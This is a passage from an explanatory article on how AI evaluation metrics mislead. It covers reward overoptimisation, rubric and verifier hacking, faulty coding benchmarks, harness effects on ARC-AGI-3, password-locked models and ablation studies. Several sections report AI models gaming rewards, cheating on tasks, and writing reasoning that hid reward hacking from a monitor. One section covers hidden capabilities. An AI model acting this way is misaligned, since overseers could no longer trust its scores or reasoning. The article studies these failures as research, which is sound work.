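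With *d* for the square root of the KL divergence and the original model's average gold score set to zero, the gold score *R* followed these formulas:

best-of-n: *R*(*d*) = *d*(α − β*d*)

reinforcement learning: *R*(*d*) = *d*(α − β log *d*)

The constants α and β depend on the proxy. Roughly, α is how fast the gold score rises at first, and β is how much the proxy's faults lower it later. The best-of-n curve peaks at *d* = α/(2β) and the reinforcement learning curve at *d* = e^(α/β − 1).

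For an illustration, take best-of-n with α = 1 and β = 0.2:

| *d* | Gold score |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 |
| 2.5 | 1.25 |
| 4 | 0.8 |
| 5 | 0 |

Meanwhile, the proxy score keeps rising roughly in proportion to *d*. Its improvement at *d* = 4 would be about four times that at *d* = 1, although the responses are no better. Gao and colleagues found the best-of-n formula from data up to n = 1,000 and successfully tested it up to n = 60,000.

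They explain the curve by two kinds of error, the first of which is noise. If a proxy score is the gold score plus an independent random error of equal variance, only half of any gain in the proxy score is real, because picking the highest score also picks lucky errors. Noise of this kind slows the rise in the gold score but never makes it fall. They attribute the fall mainly to the second kind, the proxy's errors on responses unlike any in its training data. For example, a proxy trained on answers where longer ones were better may keep rewarding length when answers become absurdly long.

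Larger proxies had a smaller β, so the gold score fell less. Proxies that predicted held-out preferences equally well also seemed about equally resistant to optimisation, regardless of their size or amount of training data. If so, developers can use ordinary validation to partly predict how a proxy will respond to optimisation, but Gao and colleagues call their evidence for this weak. They also warn that the formulas may not hold for models capable of deliberately manipulating the proxy, which theirs were not.

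### What later work changed

Gao and colleagues found no simple formula for the effect of more preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derive an upper limit on the improvement in the gold score:

gain ≤ σ√(2 min{*K*, log(1 + 2*pM*)})

- *K* is the KL divergence that the developers allow.
- *M* is the number of comparisons in the preference data.
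- σ is the standard deviation of gold scores among possible responses.
- *p* is the share of those responses that are relevant to a given prompt.

The smaller of the two quantities after "min" sets the limit. Once *K* exceeds the logarithm, further optimisation can't raise the limit and risks exploiting the proxy's errors. More data raises the limit slowly. Ignoring constants, going from a thousand comparisons to a million doubles the logarithm, which raises the limit by about 41 per cent. In experiments with a gold model of 70 billion parameters, gains grew with the data much as the formula predicts. The formula gives only an upper limit and doesn't describe how far the gold score falls after its peak.

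The same rise and fall occurs with other kinds of reward, such as *rubrics*, which are lists of criteria that a language model checks one by one. In a medical training run in *Rubric Dropout* (2026), the gold score peaked at 31.2 per cent around step 240 and then declined, while the proxy score kept rising to 72 per cent. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that stronger checkers reduced exploitation but did not prevent it when the rubric left out important faults. In those cases, judges using the rubric preferred the trained model, while judges without it preferred the original.

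In all these studies the gold score comes from other models, which may share the proxy's mistakes. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) uses a task in which a program can calculate the correct answer. A set of rules allows or blocks a request based on features such as the user's role. There are only 124,416 possible combinations of features, and the program works out which features determine the decision in each. A 4-billion-parameter model had to explain the decisions, and its true score measured how well the features it cited matched those the program identified.

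One flawed reward checked only whether the cited features were enough to determine the decision and did not penalize irrelevant ones. After 150 training steps, this reward was 0.940, but the true score had fallen from 0.731 to 0.667. The model had learned to cite almost every feature, in one case citing eight when only three mattered. Training on the true score instead raised that score to an average of 0.871 over two runs.

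Before any training, Arunkumar and colleagues ran what amounts to a dissociation test of each reward on prepared explanations. The flawed reward gave the higher score to the worse of two explanations in 20.8 per cent of pairs, and its scores were too high on average. This audit, with a short pilot run, predicted what kind of failure training would produce, but it did not reliably predict the amount of damage, which varied between replications.

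*A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) argues that training is robust to erroneous rewards. The two positions conflict less than their titles suggest. In the experiments by Arunkumar and colleagues, random errors only weakened the training signal, and rewards that still ranked explanations in nearly the right order did no harm. Errors were dangerous when they consistently favoured something the model could learn to do, such as citing more features. The overall error rate doesn't distinguish between these cases.

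### Testing again after training

A dissociation test covers the systems that existed when somebody ran it. If developers then train on the metric, they have to repeat the test on the trained system's new outputs. Choosing among finished systems has a similar effect. Best-of-n sampling drove the gold score down even though it changes no weights. A company that builds fifty versions of a model and releases the one with the highest benchmark score has optimised for that benchmark, even if no version was trained on it.

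The repeated test must also stay out of training. Vaid describes an experiment by Baker and colleagues (2025) in which a monitor could detect reward hacking by reading the agents' written reasoning. When the researchers made the monitor's verdict part of the reward and optimised strongly, the agents kept cheating but wrote reasoning that concealed it, so a clean verdict no longer meant that an agent wasn't cheating.

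Developers who reward a model for failing unsolvable tasks may get an honest model, or one that has learned to spot altered tests and cheats elsewhere. Similarly, much less misbehaviour in later models would not fully reassure METR, because those models might have learned to evade detection. METR welcomes OpenAI's practice of not training against the model's reasoning.

Developers can reserve some unsolvable tasks for testing, preferably ones that contradict themselves in a different way from any used in training, and combine them with solvable tasks that contain an opportunity to cheat. A low score still shows only that the agent didn't take the planted opportunities, as Phan and colleagues say of their own benchmark. If developers keep discarding versions of the agent until one passes the reserved test, they have selected for passing that test and need a new one to find out whether the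 cheating has stopped.

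## Metrics that fail systems which have the capability

METR counted GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating runs as failures, which may have lowered the model's score on tasks it could have done honestly. As a metric produces more of these false fails, a low score becomes weaker evidence that a model lacks the capability.

Researchers use several methods to check, independently of the metric, whether a system that failed a test has the capability. They audit the items that systems fail, or ask for the same thing in a different way. They also plant an ability in a model and hide it, or give a model a little more training to see whether an ability that seemed missing comes back.

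### Tests that reject correct repairs

SWE-bench Verified is a benchmark of 500 programming problems, each based on a fault that developers repaired in one of 12 open-source Python projects. The model gets a description of the fault but doesn't see the tests, and its fix must pass all of them. Some tests fail on the old code and should pass once the fault is fixed, while others check that the rest of the software still works.

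OpenAI made SWE-bench Verified in 2024 from the original SWE-bench. Three engineers reviewed each of 1,699 problems, and OpenAI removed those with unfair tests or unclear descriptions, but some faults remained. In the six months to February 2026, the best score rose only from 74.9 to 80.9 per cent, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the models or the benchmark caused the remaining failures.

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that the model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six software engineers reviewed each problem, and another team checked any fault they reported. The auditors found serious faults in 82 of the 138 problems (59.4 per cent).

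| Fault | Share of the 138 problems |
|---|---|
| Narrow tests, which demand a particular way of writing the repair | 35.5% |
| Wide tests, which check for features the description doesn't mention | 18.8% |
| Other faults | 5.1% |

In one task with narrow tests, the system must make a program that draws diagrams of code take account of type hints, which are notes on what kind of data a variable holds. The tests import a function called `get_annotation`, which the description never mentions, so a fix that works perfectly but uses another name fails with an import error. Another task, with wide tests, comes from a change that dealt with three separate faults in a mathematical function. The tests cover all three faults, although the description covers only one.

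These faults show that the benchmark can reject correct work. Showing that a particular failure was false also requires checking what the model submitted. OpenAI did this for the mathematical function and reports that models often repaired the fault in the description and then failed the tests for the other two. It does not count such cases across the benchmark, so 59.4 per cent is a share of problems, not of failed answers.

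The auditors chose problems that o3 found hard, so their figure is also not the share of faulty problems in the whole benchmark. The 82 faulty problems are 16.4 per cent of the benchmark's 500. If no system could pass any of them, the highest possible score would be 83.6 per cent, only a little above the best score at the time.

### Remembered repairs

The same investigation found evidence of false passes. GPT-5.2 had solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. One came from the web framework Django, and its tests require a parameter called `edit_only` that the description doesn't explicitly ask for. GPT-5.2's written reasoning mentioned the parameter and roughly which version of Django had introduced it. The model had apparently learned this from Django's release notes during training.

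OpenAI then had GPT-5 question three other models about every problem in the benchmark, for up to 15 turns each, to find out what they had memorized. Another model checked that GPT-5's questions hadn't given away too much. Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Flash and a version of GPT-5.2 could all reproduce the original repair, or exact details of the description, for some problems. Claude Opus 4.5 also quoted a programmer's comment from the code word for word.

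A model that can recite a repair might also have been able to work it out, so these recitations don't prove that any particular pass was false. The `edit_only` case is stronger evidence because being able to repair the fault isn't enough to pass. A good programmer who had never seen the original repair would probably fail, and a weaker one who remembered it could pass. SWE-bench Verified therefore dissociates from programming ability in both directions, sometimes on a single problem, and changing the pass mark can't correct that.

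### An audit of the replacement

OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommended SWE-bench Pro, which has longer and more realistic tasks. It withdrew that recommendation in July 2026 in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. Over eight months, the best models' pass rate on the 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3 per cent to 80.3 per cent.

An automatic filter flagged 286 suspicious tasks, which OpenAI then reviewed in two ways. In one review, AI agents ran the tests and inspected the code and the models' attempts, and a researcher made the final decision. This review found 200 broken tasks, or 27.4 per cent of the benchmark. In the other, five software engineers judged each task and together identified 249 as broken, or 34.1 per cent. OpenAI estimates that about 30 per cent of the benchmark's tasks are broken. The engineers reviewed only the flagged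 tasks, so they couldn't find faults in the other 445.

Some faults, such as weak tests, let incomplete repairs pass. For 9.4 per cent of the benchmark's tasks, the engineers chose weak tests as the main fault more often than any other. In the agents' review, the figure was 4.1 per cent.

The best score also implies that models pass many broken tasks. A score of 80.3 per cent means 587 passes, but the engineers judged only 482 tasks sound, so at least 105 of the passes must be on tasks they called broken. Weak tests can explain at most 69 of these. In the other 36 or more, the model passed despite an unfair test or a misleading description, perhaps by making a lucky guess, following the project's conventions or remembering the original code.

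OpenAI carried out both audits, and the benchmarks score its models, among others. This gives it a stronger motive to look for faults in the benchmarks when its models fail than when they succeed, and the first audit began with problems that an OpenAI model had failed. But the evidence about remembered repairs counted against OpenAI's own GPT-5.2, and the company had built one of the benchmarks and recommended the other. Outsiders can also easily check the published examples, because the tests are public.

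### Two scores for GPT-6 Astra

A sound test can still give a model too little opportunity to show what it can do. That opportunity depends largely on the *harness*, the software that presents the test to the model and determines what the model can remember from one step to the next.

The dispute over harnesses concerns ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar games without instructions. According to the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), players have to explore, infer the goal, build an internal model of how the game works and plan their actions. People can solve every game. The score depends on the number of actions a player takes. As The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* explains, the formula for each level is:

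score = (human actions ÷ AI actions)², up to a maximum of 1

An AI that needs 100 actions where a person needs 10 therefore gets 1 per cent for that level.

OpenAI argued in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (July 2026) that the official harness had held GPT-5.6 Sol back. The harness deleted the model's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again. It could still see its past moves and some brief notes, but once the history exceeded 175,000 characters, the harness dropped the oldest part. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and had the model summarise old material (*compaction*), the score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent.

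ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, later tested GPT-6 Astra in two ways. Its Standard harness is the same for every company's models and lets a model carry forward notes that it chooses to keep. Its Provider Adapter harness uses the memory features that the model's developer designed, which for Astra means retained reasoning and compaction. The scores in ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* are for games that are not public:

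| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The two usually quoted scores, 62.7 and 99.9 per cent, come from different effort settings, but the gap is about as large when both are measured at maximum effort. ARC Prize's policy is to use a single run for each score, so the small differences within the last column may be due to chance.

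Whether 62.7 per cent is a false fail depends on the target capability. If the target is the ability to learn unfamiliar games, the Standard score is too low, because the same model solved almost all the games when it could remember its own reasoning. If the target is the ability to learn them with no memory except written notes, the Standard score may correctly show that Astra is worse at this. ARC Prize takes a position close to the second. It says in its testing policy that the harnesses "answer different evaluation questions" and that it reports their results separately. It also thinks a future artificial general intelligence should be able to solve the games with the Standard harness.

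The false-fail reading fits the benchmark's stated purpose better. The benchmark is meant to test exploring, inferring goals and planning, which don't obviously include the skill of writing notes to recover a lost train of thought. The people who set the human baseline didn't lose their train of thought after every move. The Standard harness is still useful because it is the only one of the two that treats every company's models alike. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that press reports, including its own, compared Astra's 99.9 per cent with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8 per cent, which came from the Standard harness. Astra scored 62.7 per cent on that harness.

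A harness can also raise a score by supplying knowledge of the task. In a test with Duke University that The Decoder describes, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1 per cent on a game that had a hand-built harness and 0 per cent on an unfamiliar game. The first score reflects what the builder knew about the game. In The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, François Chollet, a co-founder of ARC Prize, rules out harnesses that contain knowledge of the benchmark but accepts general settings that every customer can use. Retained reasoning and compaction are general settings, so Astra's higher score is good evidence that it could learn the games.

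### The dispute over *The Illusion of Thinking*

*The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), by Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple, tested models that write out their reasoning before they answer, such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, on four kinds of puzzle that get harder with more pieces. Researchers argued that year about whether a low score showed that models can't reason or only that they couldn't write out a long answer.

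One puzzle was the Tower of Hanoi, in which a player moves a stack of discs from one peg to another, one disc at a time, without putting a larger disc on a smaller one. The shortest solution for N discs has 2^N − 1 moves, or 31 for five discs and 1,023 for ten. The model had to list every move, and a program checked the list.

On easy puzzles, ordinary models did as well as reasoning models or better. Reasoning helped on medium-difficulty puzzles. Once the puzzles passed a certain size, both kinds of model scored zero. As the reasoning models approached that point, they wrote less reasoning, although they were well below their output limit. Putting the solution procedure in the prompt hardly helped. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that the models' reasoning breaks down beyond a certain complexity.

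The best-known reply was *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), by Alex Lawsen, with the model Claude Opus as co-author. It makes three main objections:

- The longest solutions don't fit within the models' output limit, and some models wrote that they were stopping to keep the answer short.
- In River Crossing, another of the puzzles, pairs of people cross a river under restrictions on who may be left with whom. With six or more pairs and a boat for three, no solution exists, yet the models got zero for not finding one.
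- When asked for a short program that prints the solution for 15 discs, instead of the moves themselves, several models wrote a correct one.

Lawsen later called the reply a joke that had gone viral, and it contained mistakes, but its objections are still worth considering.

The output limit of 64,000 tokens (words or parts of words) explains some of the failures. If a move takes about ten tokens, the solution for 12 discs fits (4,095 moves) and the solution for 13 doesn't (8,191 moves). But the models were already failing at around ten discs, where the solution takes only about 10,000 tokens.

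Occasional slips may explain more of the failures, because a single illegal move makes the whole answer wrong. The ten-disc Tower of Hanoi takes at least 1,023 moves. A model that gets each move right with probability 0.999, independently of the others, solves it 36 per cent of the time, and at 0.99 it almost never does. The score can fall to zero even though the model follows the right method and makes an error only once in a hundred moves. Whether this is a false fail depends on whether the target capability is knowing the method or carrying it out reliably.

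The objection about River Crossing is correct for the impossible puzzles. A zero on those puzzles carries no information about the model, just as a pass on a task in *ImpossibleBench* can't be an honest solution. But Claude 3.7 Sonnet also failed the puzzle with three pairs, which can be solved in 11 moves, although it solved the Tower of Hanoi with five discs in 31 moves.

The successful programs are weaker evidence than they seem, because the Tower of Hanoi is a standard exercise in programming courses and a model may remember the program. Writing the program shows that the model knows the procedure, but when the Apple researchers supplied a procedure in one experiment, the models still failed to carry it out.

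*Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (Dellibarda Varela et al., 2025) repeated two of the original study's puzzles with models from that year. Models were asked for the Tower of Hanoi solution a few moves at a time, so the length of the answer was no longer an obstacle, but they still had trouble at around eight discs. In River Crossing, when given only solvable puzzles, models solved some with more than 100 pairs. The original study therefore seems to have found a real weakness on the Tower of Hanoi but greatly underestimated the models on River Crossing.

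### Hidden and erased abilities

In these disputes, nobody knew for certain what the models could do. Researchers can avoid this uncertainty by creating the false fail themselves.

In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (2024), Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues trained a model to answer like a much weaker one unless the prompt contained a password. With the password, the model showed its full ability, which is independent evidence that it had the capability. Without the password, any ordinary test gave a false negative.

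The researchers then tried to recover the ability without the password. Further training on a few good answers often restored it fully and sometimes unlocked abilities in other subjects. Reinforcement learning often worked too, when the researchers could grade answers but had no good ones to show the model. A low score is better evidence of inability after such training than before it. However, the locks were artificial, and a model that had learned to hide an ability in some other way might be harder to unlock.

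*Unlearning* means training a model to lose particular information, such as dangerous knowledge. A model that no longer answers questions about that information may have lost it or may only have stopped giving it. To find out which, Deeb and Roger (*Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, 2024) retrained a model on some of the unlearned facts and tested it on others. They chose facts that couldn't be guessed from one another, so the retraining couldn't teach the model the test facts. The model recovered 88 per cent of its original accuracy on the test facts.

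Facts that the researchers added in extra training were harder to recover after unlearning than facts from the model's original training. Results on added facts may therefore be a poor guide to how well unlearning removes facts learned in the original training.

### Available, taught or supplied

A model that fails a test and then passes with help may have lacked the capability at first. Suppose a model fails the reading test and then passes after seeing ten worked examples. It may have been able to read all along and needed only to see the answer format, in which case the test failed a capable model. But the examples may instead have taught it something new or contained clues to the answers, and in those cases the original fail was correct.

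Deeb and Roger ruled out teaching through their choice of facts. For skills, researchers can give the same help to a model known to lack the ability. If ten examples improve that model just as much, the examples are probably teaching the skill. The password-locked models recovered their abilities from so few examples that teaching is unlikely to explain the recovery, at least for difficult skills.

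The wording of a question can also supply the answer. In *Learned but Not Expressed*, Shigemura (2026) asked three language models for short stories and practical advice, and looked for solutions without a proper cause, such as divine intervention or an unexplained coincidence. None of the 300 responses contained one. When asked outright for examples of such solutions, the models gave them in 75 of 90 attempts, with rates of 80 to 87 per cent for the individual models. Shigemura concludes that the models have the capability but suppress it.

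The evidence for suppression is weak. One of Shigemura's two questions asked for explanations "such as supernatural intervention or unexplained coincidence", so a model could succeed by expanding on those examples. The first 300 prompts never asked for such solutions, and a person who wants advice about a deadline is unlikely to want one. Shigemura also classified all the responses himself and counted the solution as absent in doubtful cases. The study does show that counting what a model produces without being asked is a bad way to measure what it can produce.

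Help is more informative when researchers control exactly what it contains. Hu, Potetz and colleagues (2026), in *Where MLLMs Fail and Why*, broke ten tasks with images or videos into 46 smaller ones. For example, a model that puts events from several camera views in the wrong order may be bad at reasoning about time, or it may have misjudged where a camera was. The researchers tested 12 models on each step under three conditions: without help, with the correct answers to the earlier steps it depends on, and with wrong answers to them. They measured how much the correct answers helped:

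share of errors removed = (accuracy with correct answers − accuracy without help) ÷ (1 − accuracy without help)

| Kind of step | Without help | With correct earlier answers | Errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perception | 0.59 | 0.80 | about 51% |
| Spatial | 0.56 | 0.67 | 25% |
| Temporal | 0.46 | 0.61 | 28% |
| Cognitive | 0.41 | 0.72 | 54% |

Without help, the models looked worst at cognitive steps, which involve reasoning and planning. When given the correct answers to earlier steps, they did better at cognitive steps than at spatial and temporal ones. Hu and colleagues conclude that more than half of the cognitive errors came from mistakes earlier in the task, whereas most of the spatial and temporal errors reflected real deficits.

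They also supplied one earlier answer at a time. The most useful single answer produced 84 per cent of the gain from supplying all of them, but it was rarely the answer to the models' weakest step. In tasks with many earlier steps, supplying the answer to the weakest step gave only 36 per cent of the full gain, compared with 76 per cent for the most useful answer. Scores for each step would therefore often point to the wrong cause.

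The wrong answers complicate the conclusion about reasoning. They lowered perception and spatial scores in all 12 models but raised cognitive scores in 10 of them. In long planning tasks, wrong answers eventually helped about as much as correct ones. The models must have benefited from something other than the information in the answers, perhaps from seeing how the problem divides into steps.

Dividing a problem into steps is arguably part of reasoning. If the help divided the problems for the models, some of the 54 per cent is a real deficit that the help concealed, not an error from an earlier step. The comparison between correct and wrong answers is also uneven, because the correct ones sometimes came with boxes or paths drawn on the image and the wrong ones were always text. Giving models the earlier questions without answers would show how much of the improvement comes from the division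 into steps alone.

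## Removing parts of a model to see whether the metric responds

Hu and colleagues gave models help and measured how far their scores rose. Researchers can also remove parts of a model and measure how far its scores fall. On a good metric, the score should drop when they remove the parts that carry the target capability and stay about the same when they remove equally important parts that do something else.

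Disabling parts of a model can reveal both false passes and false fails in a multiple-choice reading test. Suppose researchers disable the parts the model needs to understand passages, and confirm with open questions that it no longer understands them. If it still scores 85 per cent, the test has given a false pass. The test gives a false fail if the score collapses when researchers disable only the parts that produce the letters A to D.

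### Running an ablation test

1. Find the components that seem to carry the capability. A component can be a single unit (one number in the network's internal state), a group of units or a whole layer.
2. Choose what to put in their place.
3. Run the model with the replacement and leave everything else alone.
4. Score it on the target task and on comparison tasks of similar difficulty, with the same answer format.
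5. Repeat with an equal number of randomly chosen components, several times.
6. Find the components for a comparison task, ablate those instead, and score both tasks again.

For the first step, some researchers compare a unit's *activation*, the value it takes, on two kinds of input. Others estimate its effect on the answer:

importance ≈ (activation on an altered input − activation on the original) × gradient

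The gradient is how much the answer's score changes for each one-point increase in activation. If the activation rises from 2 to 5 and the gradient is −0.4, the estimated effect is 3 × −0.4 = −1.2. This avoids running the model once for every component, but it is an approximation, so researchers still have to do the ablation.

The choice of replacement value can affect the result. Zero is the simplest choice, but a unit that normally varies between 9 and 11 may never be zero in an undamaged model. Later layers then receive values unlike any they received in training, and the model may break down even if the unit carried nothing important. Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2025), in *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?*, consider the unit's average value less harmful but still potentially outside the normal range. They prefer to use the unit's value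 from another real input. For example, while the model reads "The keys on the cabinet", they insert values from "The key on the cabinet", which carry the wrong information about whether the verb should be plural.

Some capabilities don't correspond to individual units. *Directional ablation* removes one direction from the whole internal state *x*:

*x*′ = *x* − *d*(*d*ᵀ*x*)

Here *d* is a vector of length 1. If *x* is (3, 4) and *d* is (1, 0), the result is (0, 4). *Unveiling Language-Specific Features in Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) removes features tied to one language this way, then checks how well the model predicts text in that language and in others.

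The table below shows two possible results of the whole procedure. The numbers are invented, and they give accuracy in per cent.

| Components removed | Specific deficit: reading | Specific deficit: arithmetic | General damage: reading | General damage: arithmetic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85 | 80 | 85 | 80 |
| Reading components | 40 | 78 | 40 | 37 |
| Arithmetic components | 83 | 35 | 44 | 35 |
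| Random components | 84 | 79 | 84 | 79 |

Removing the reading components lowers the reading score by 45 points in both models, while removing random components lowers it by one. The reading test alone therefore gives the same evidence for a reading mechanism in both models, but their arithmetic scores differ. Reading falls 43 points more than arithmetic in the model with the specific deficit, but only 2 points more in the model with general damage, where the removed components probably do something that both tests need.

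The arithmetic components are in the table to check Teuber's worry, that reading might simply be the more fragile task.

### Formal and functional competence

*Dissociating Language and Thought in Large Language Models* (Mahowald, Blank and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes two kinds of competence, and much of the work on ablating language models concerns this distinction. *Formal linguistic competence* is knowledge of a language's rules and patterns, such as knowing to write "The dogs in my bedroom are asleep" and not "is asleep". *Functional linguistic competence* is the ability to use language in the world, which also requires reasoning, factual knowledge and social understanding.

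In people, language and reasoning dissociate. Brain scans show a network of areas in the frontal and temporal lobes that responds when people read or hear sentences but not when they do arithmetic or follow computer code. People with global aphasia, who have lost nearly all language, can still play chess, solve arithmetic problems and reason about cause and effect.

Mahowald and colleagues warn against judging a model's reasoning by its language skill, or the reverse. If a model writes well but reasons badly, treating fluency as a sign of good reasoning produces a false pass, and treating factual mistakes as a sign of poor language produces a false fail. They suggest that a model may need separate mechanisms for language and reasoning to use language as people do, and ablation is one way to look for those mechanisms.

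### Language units

AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues (2024), in *The LLM Language Network*, borrowed a method neuroscientists use to find the brain's language areas. They gave each model 240 sentences and 240 strings of made-up words, all 12 words long, and picked the units whose activations differed most between the two. Then they set those units to zero in ten models and tested the models' grammar and general language understanding on three benchmarks. For comparison, they zeroed the same number of randomly chosen units, making three such selections per model.

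Removing a selected 0.125 per cent of the units was enough to lower the scores. That is about 164 of the 131,072 units in an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. The effect size (Cohen's *d*, the difference between two averages divided by the spread of the scores) was 0.8, which counts as large, compared with 0.1 for random units. Mistral-7B repeated the word "fool" after "The quick brown fox" when a selected 1 per cent of its units were removed, but still gave the usual ending, "jumps over the lazy dog", when as many random units were removed.

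A model that can only repeat one word looks like it has general damage, whereas a person with aphasia who can still play chess has lost something more specific. Hanna and colleagues offer an explanation. Some units have activations up to 20 times larger than others in the same layer, so they also tend to show large differences between any two kinds of input. Models depend on these units so heavily that storing their values imprecisely badly damages their performance. AlKhamissi and colleagues may therefore have included some of these outliers among the language units they zeroed. Their comparison with random units doesn't rule this out, because the random units match the language units in number but not in size of activation.

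The study also lacks the comparison task that would separate the two columns of the invented table. AlKhamissi and colleagues concede that the split between language and thought "is not evident in LLMs". A model without its language units can't understand a question, so it fails every task given in words, including reasoning tasks. Its reasoning may still be intact, which would make its failures on the reasoning tasks false fails, but the scores can't show whether it is.

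A test with fewer words might help, such as the sums Hanna and colleagues gave Llama-3, which were written only in symbols ("25 + 3 ="). If a model without its language units could still do those sums but not grammar, the case for a specific deficit would be much stronger. The language units responded more to sentences than to equations or computer code, which gives some reason to expect this result.

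### Removing everything else

Ablating a component shows at most that a model needs it. It doesn't show that the component can do the task, or that researchers have found all the parts involved. Hanna and colleagues therefore look for a *circuit*, a small part of the model that can do a task while they disrupt the rest. They measure how well it does with a score called faithfulness:

*F* = (*m*_C − *m*_0) ÷ (*m* − *m*_0)

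- *m* is the score of the whole model.
- *m*_C is the score when only the circuit works normally.
- *m*_0 is the score when nothing does.

If the three scores are 0.90, 0.78 and 0.10, faithfulness is 0.68/0.80, or 0.85. For each of ten tasks, Hanna and colleagues looked for the smallest circuit with a faithfulness of at least 0.85, in five models with 2 to 8 billion parameters. Half the tasks were formal, such as making a verb agree with its subject, and half were functional, such as naming a country's capital.

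Two measures of similarity between circuits gave different results. The first was the overlap in their connections, on a scale where 1 means identical circuits. The median overlap was 0.15 between circuits for formal tasks and 0.11 between circuits for formal and functional tasks. This gives little support for a single language network, because circuits for two grammar tasks were hardly more alike than circuits for grammar and geography.

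The second test is whether circuits can do each other's tasks. Circuits for one formal task had a median faithfulness of 0.11 on another formal task. Between formal and functional tasks, the medians were 0.01 and 0.05, depending on the direction. Grouping the tasks by these results separated all the formal tasks from the functional ones. Hanna and colleagues see this as evidence of a divide, but a circuit that recovers only 11 per cent of the performance on another formal task is hardly doing that task.

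### Claims of crossed deficits

AlKhamissi and colleagues also looked for units that support hard reasoning and units that support *theory of mind*, the ability to work out what other people believe. They found evidence for reasoning units in three of ten models and for theory-of-mind units in four.

In *Evaluating Contrast Localizer for Identifying Causal Units in Social & Mathematical Tasks*, Jamaa, AlKhamissi and colleagues (2025) followed this up with 16 models and stricter controls. They looked for theory-of-mind units by comparing activations on stories about false beliefs with activations on stories about outdated photographs, and for mathematics units by comparing activations on hard and easy sums. They then zeroed the highest-ranked 1 per cent of units, the lowest-ranked 1 per cent, and 15 random selections.

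The method failed. Removing the highest-ranked units lowered scores no more than removing the control units, and on a set of mathematics problems, removing the lowest-ranked units lowered scores significantly more. The crossed comparison also failed. On all three theory-of-mind benchmarks, removing the mathematics units lowered scores more than removing the theory-of-mind units did. A study with only random units as a control would have missed part of this. Jamaa and colleagues attribute the failure partly to the narrow choice of stories and sums. They also had the models write an answer, whereas the earlier study compared the probabilities of the options, so some of the losses may reflect trouble with answering.

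The strongest evidence for crossed deficits comes from Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*. They tested six models with 24 to 123 billion parameters on 46 tasks from four domains. For each task, they estimated every neuron's importance with the gradient method, then ablated the top 0.1 per cent while the model did each of the other 45 tasks.

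| Domain of the ablated neurons | Loss of accuracy on other tasks in the domain | Loss on tasks in other domains |
|---|---|---|
| Language | 20.4% | under 0.5% |
| Formal reasoning | 32.0% | 3.0% |
| Physical reasoning | 16.0% | 4.1% |
| Social reasoning | 7.9% | 2.0% |

This design has a better control than removing random units. There are as many arithmetic neurons as grammar neurons, and they are important to the model's performance elsewhere, yet removing them does little harm to grammar. The undamaged models were about equally accurate in every domain (81 to 85 per cent), so differences in starting accuracy are unlikely to explain the result. Replacing activations with zeros, averages or values from an altered problem gave similar results. With their language neurons removed, the models made grammatical errors but mostly reasoned as before, which AlKhamissi and colleagues had been unable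 to show.

AlKhamissi and colleagues zeroed the outputs of whole layers at chosen positions, which changed the input to every later layer. Han and colleagues instead ablated neurons within layers, selecting those that affected particular grammatical decisions. A model can still understand a question without those neurons.

Vocabulary might also produce this pattern, because tasks about objects share words, and so do tasks about feelings. Han and colleagues reply that GPT-2, an old model that can't do the reasoning tasks, represents the meanings of the words but has no such division between kinds of reasoning. This weakens the vocabulary explanation, but GPT-2 differs from the newer models in much more than reasoning. Some of the loss within domains probably also comes from close variants of the same task, such as the same kind of sum in different formats. The social result is also modest,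 since removing physical neurons caused a 4.1 per cent loss outside the physical domain, about half the loss that removing social neurons caused within the social domain.

*When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* (2026) ablated neurons selective for Chinese or English in 17 models and measured how much worse each model became at predicting text in the two languages. Removing Chinese neurons hurt prediction of Chinese text more than English text in every model, but removing English neurons hurt English significantly more than Chinese in only five, so only those five show a full double dissociation.

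A common statistical test would have hidden this, because it checks whether the sum of the two differences is above zero, which it was in all 17 models. If removing Chinese neurons lowers the Chinese score by 40 points more than the English score, and removing English neurons lowers both scores equally, the sum is still 40. Researchers who claim a double dissociation have to test each difference separately.

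The asymmetry also reversed when the study ranked neurons by the size of their activations instead of by their estimated effect. The English result was then significant in seven of nine models, while the Chinese result, which had always been significant before, was not significant in two. The study concludes only that some language-specific structure exists in most models.

Other recent ablation studies support narrower claims. *On the Analogy between Human Brain and LLMs* (2025) removed neurons that matter for particular parts of speech. This distorted 46.3 per cent of verbs and 22.3 per cent of nouns, compared with under 5 per cent for random neurons. The comparison with random neurons can't show whether removing the verb neurons spares nouns. *Computational Lesions in Multilingual Language Models Separate Shared and Language-specific Brain Alignment* (2026) does compare different targeted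 removals. It zeroed parameters important for English, Chinese and French together, and then parameters important for only one of them. Zeroing the single-language parameters produced more selective impairments.

### Brain prediction scores

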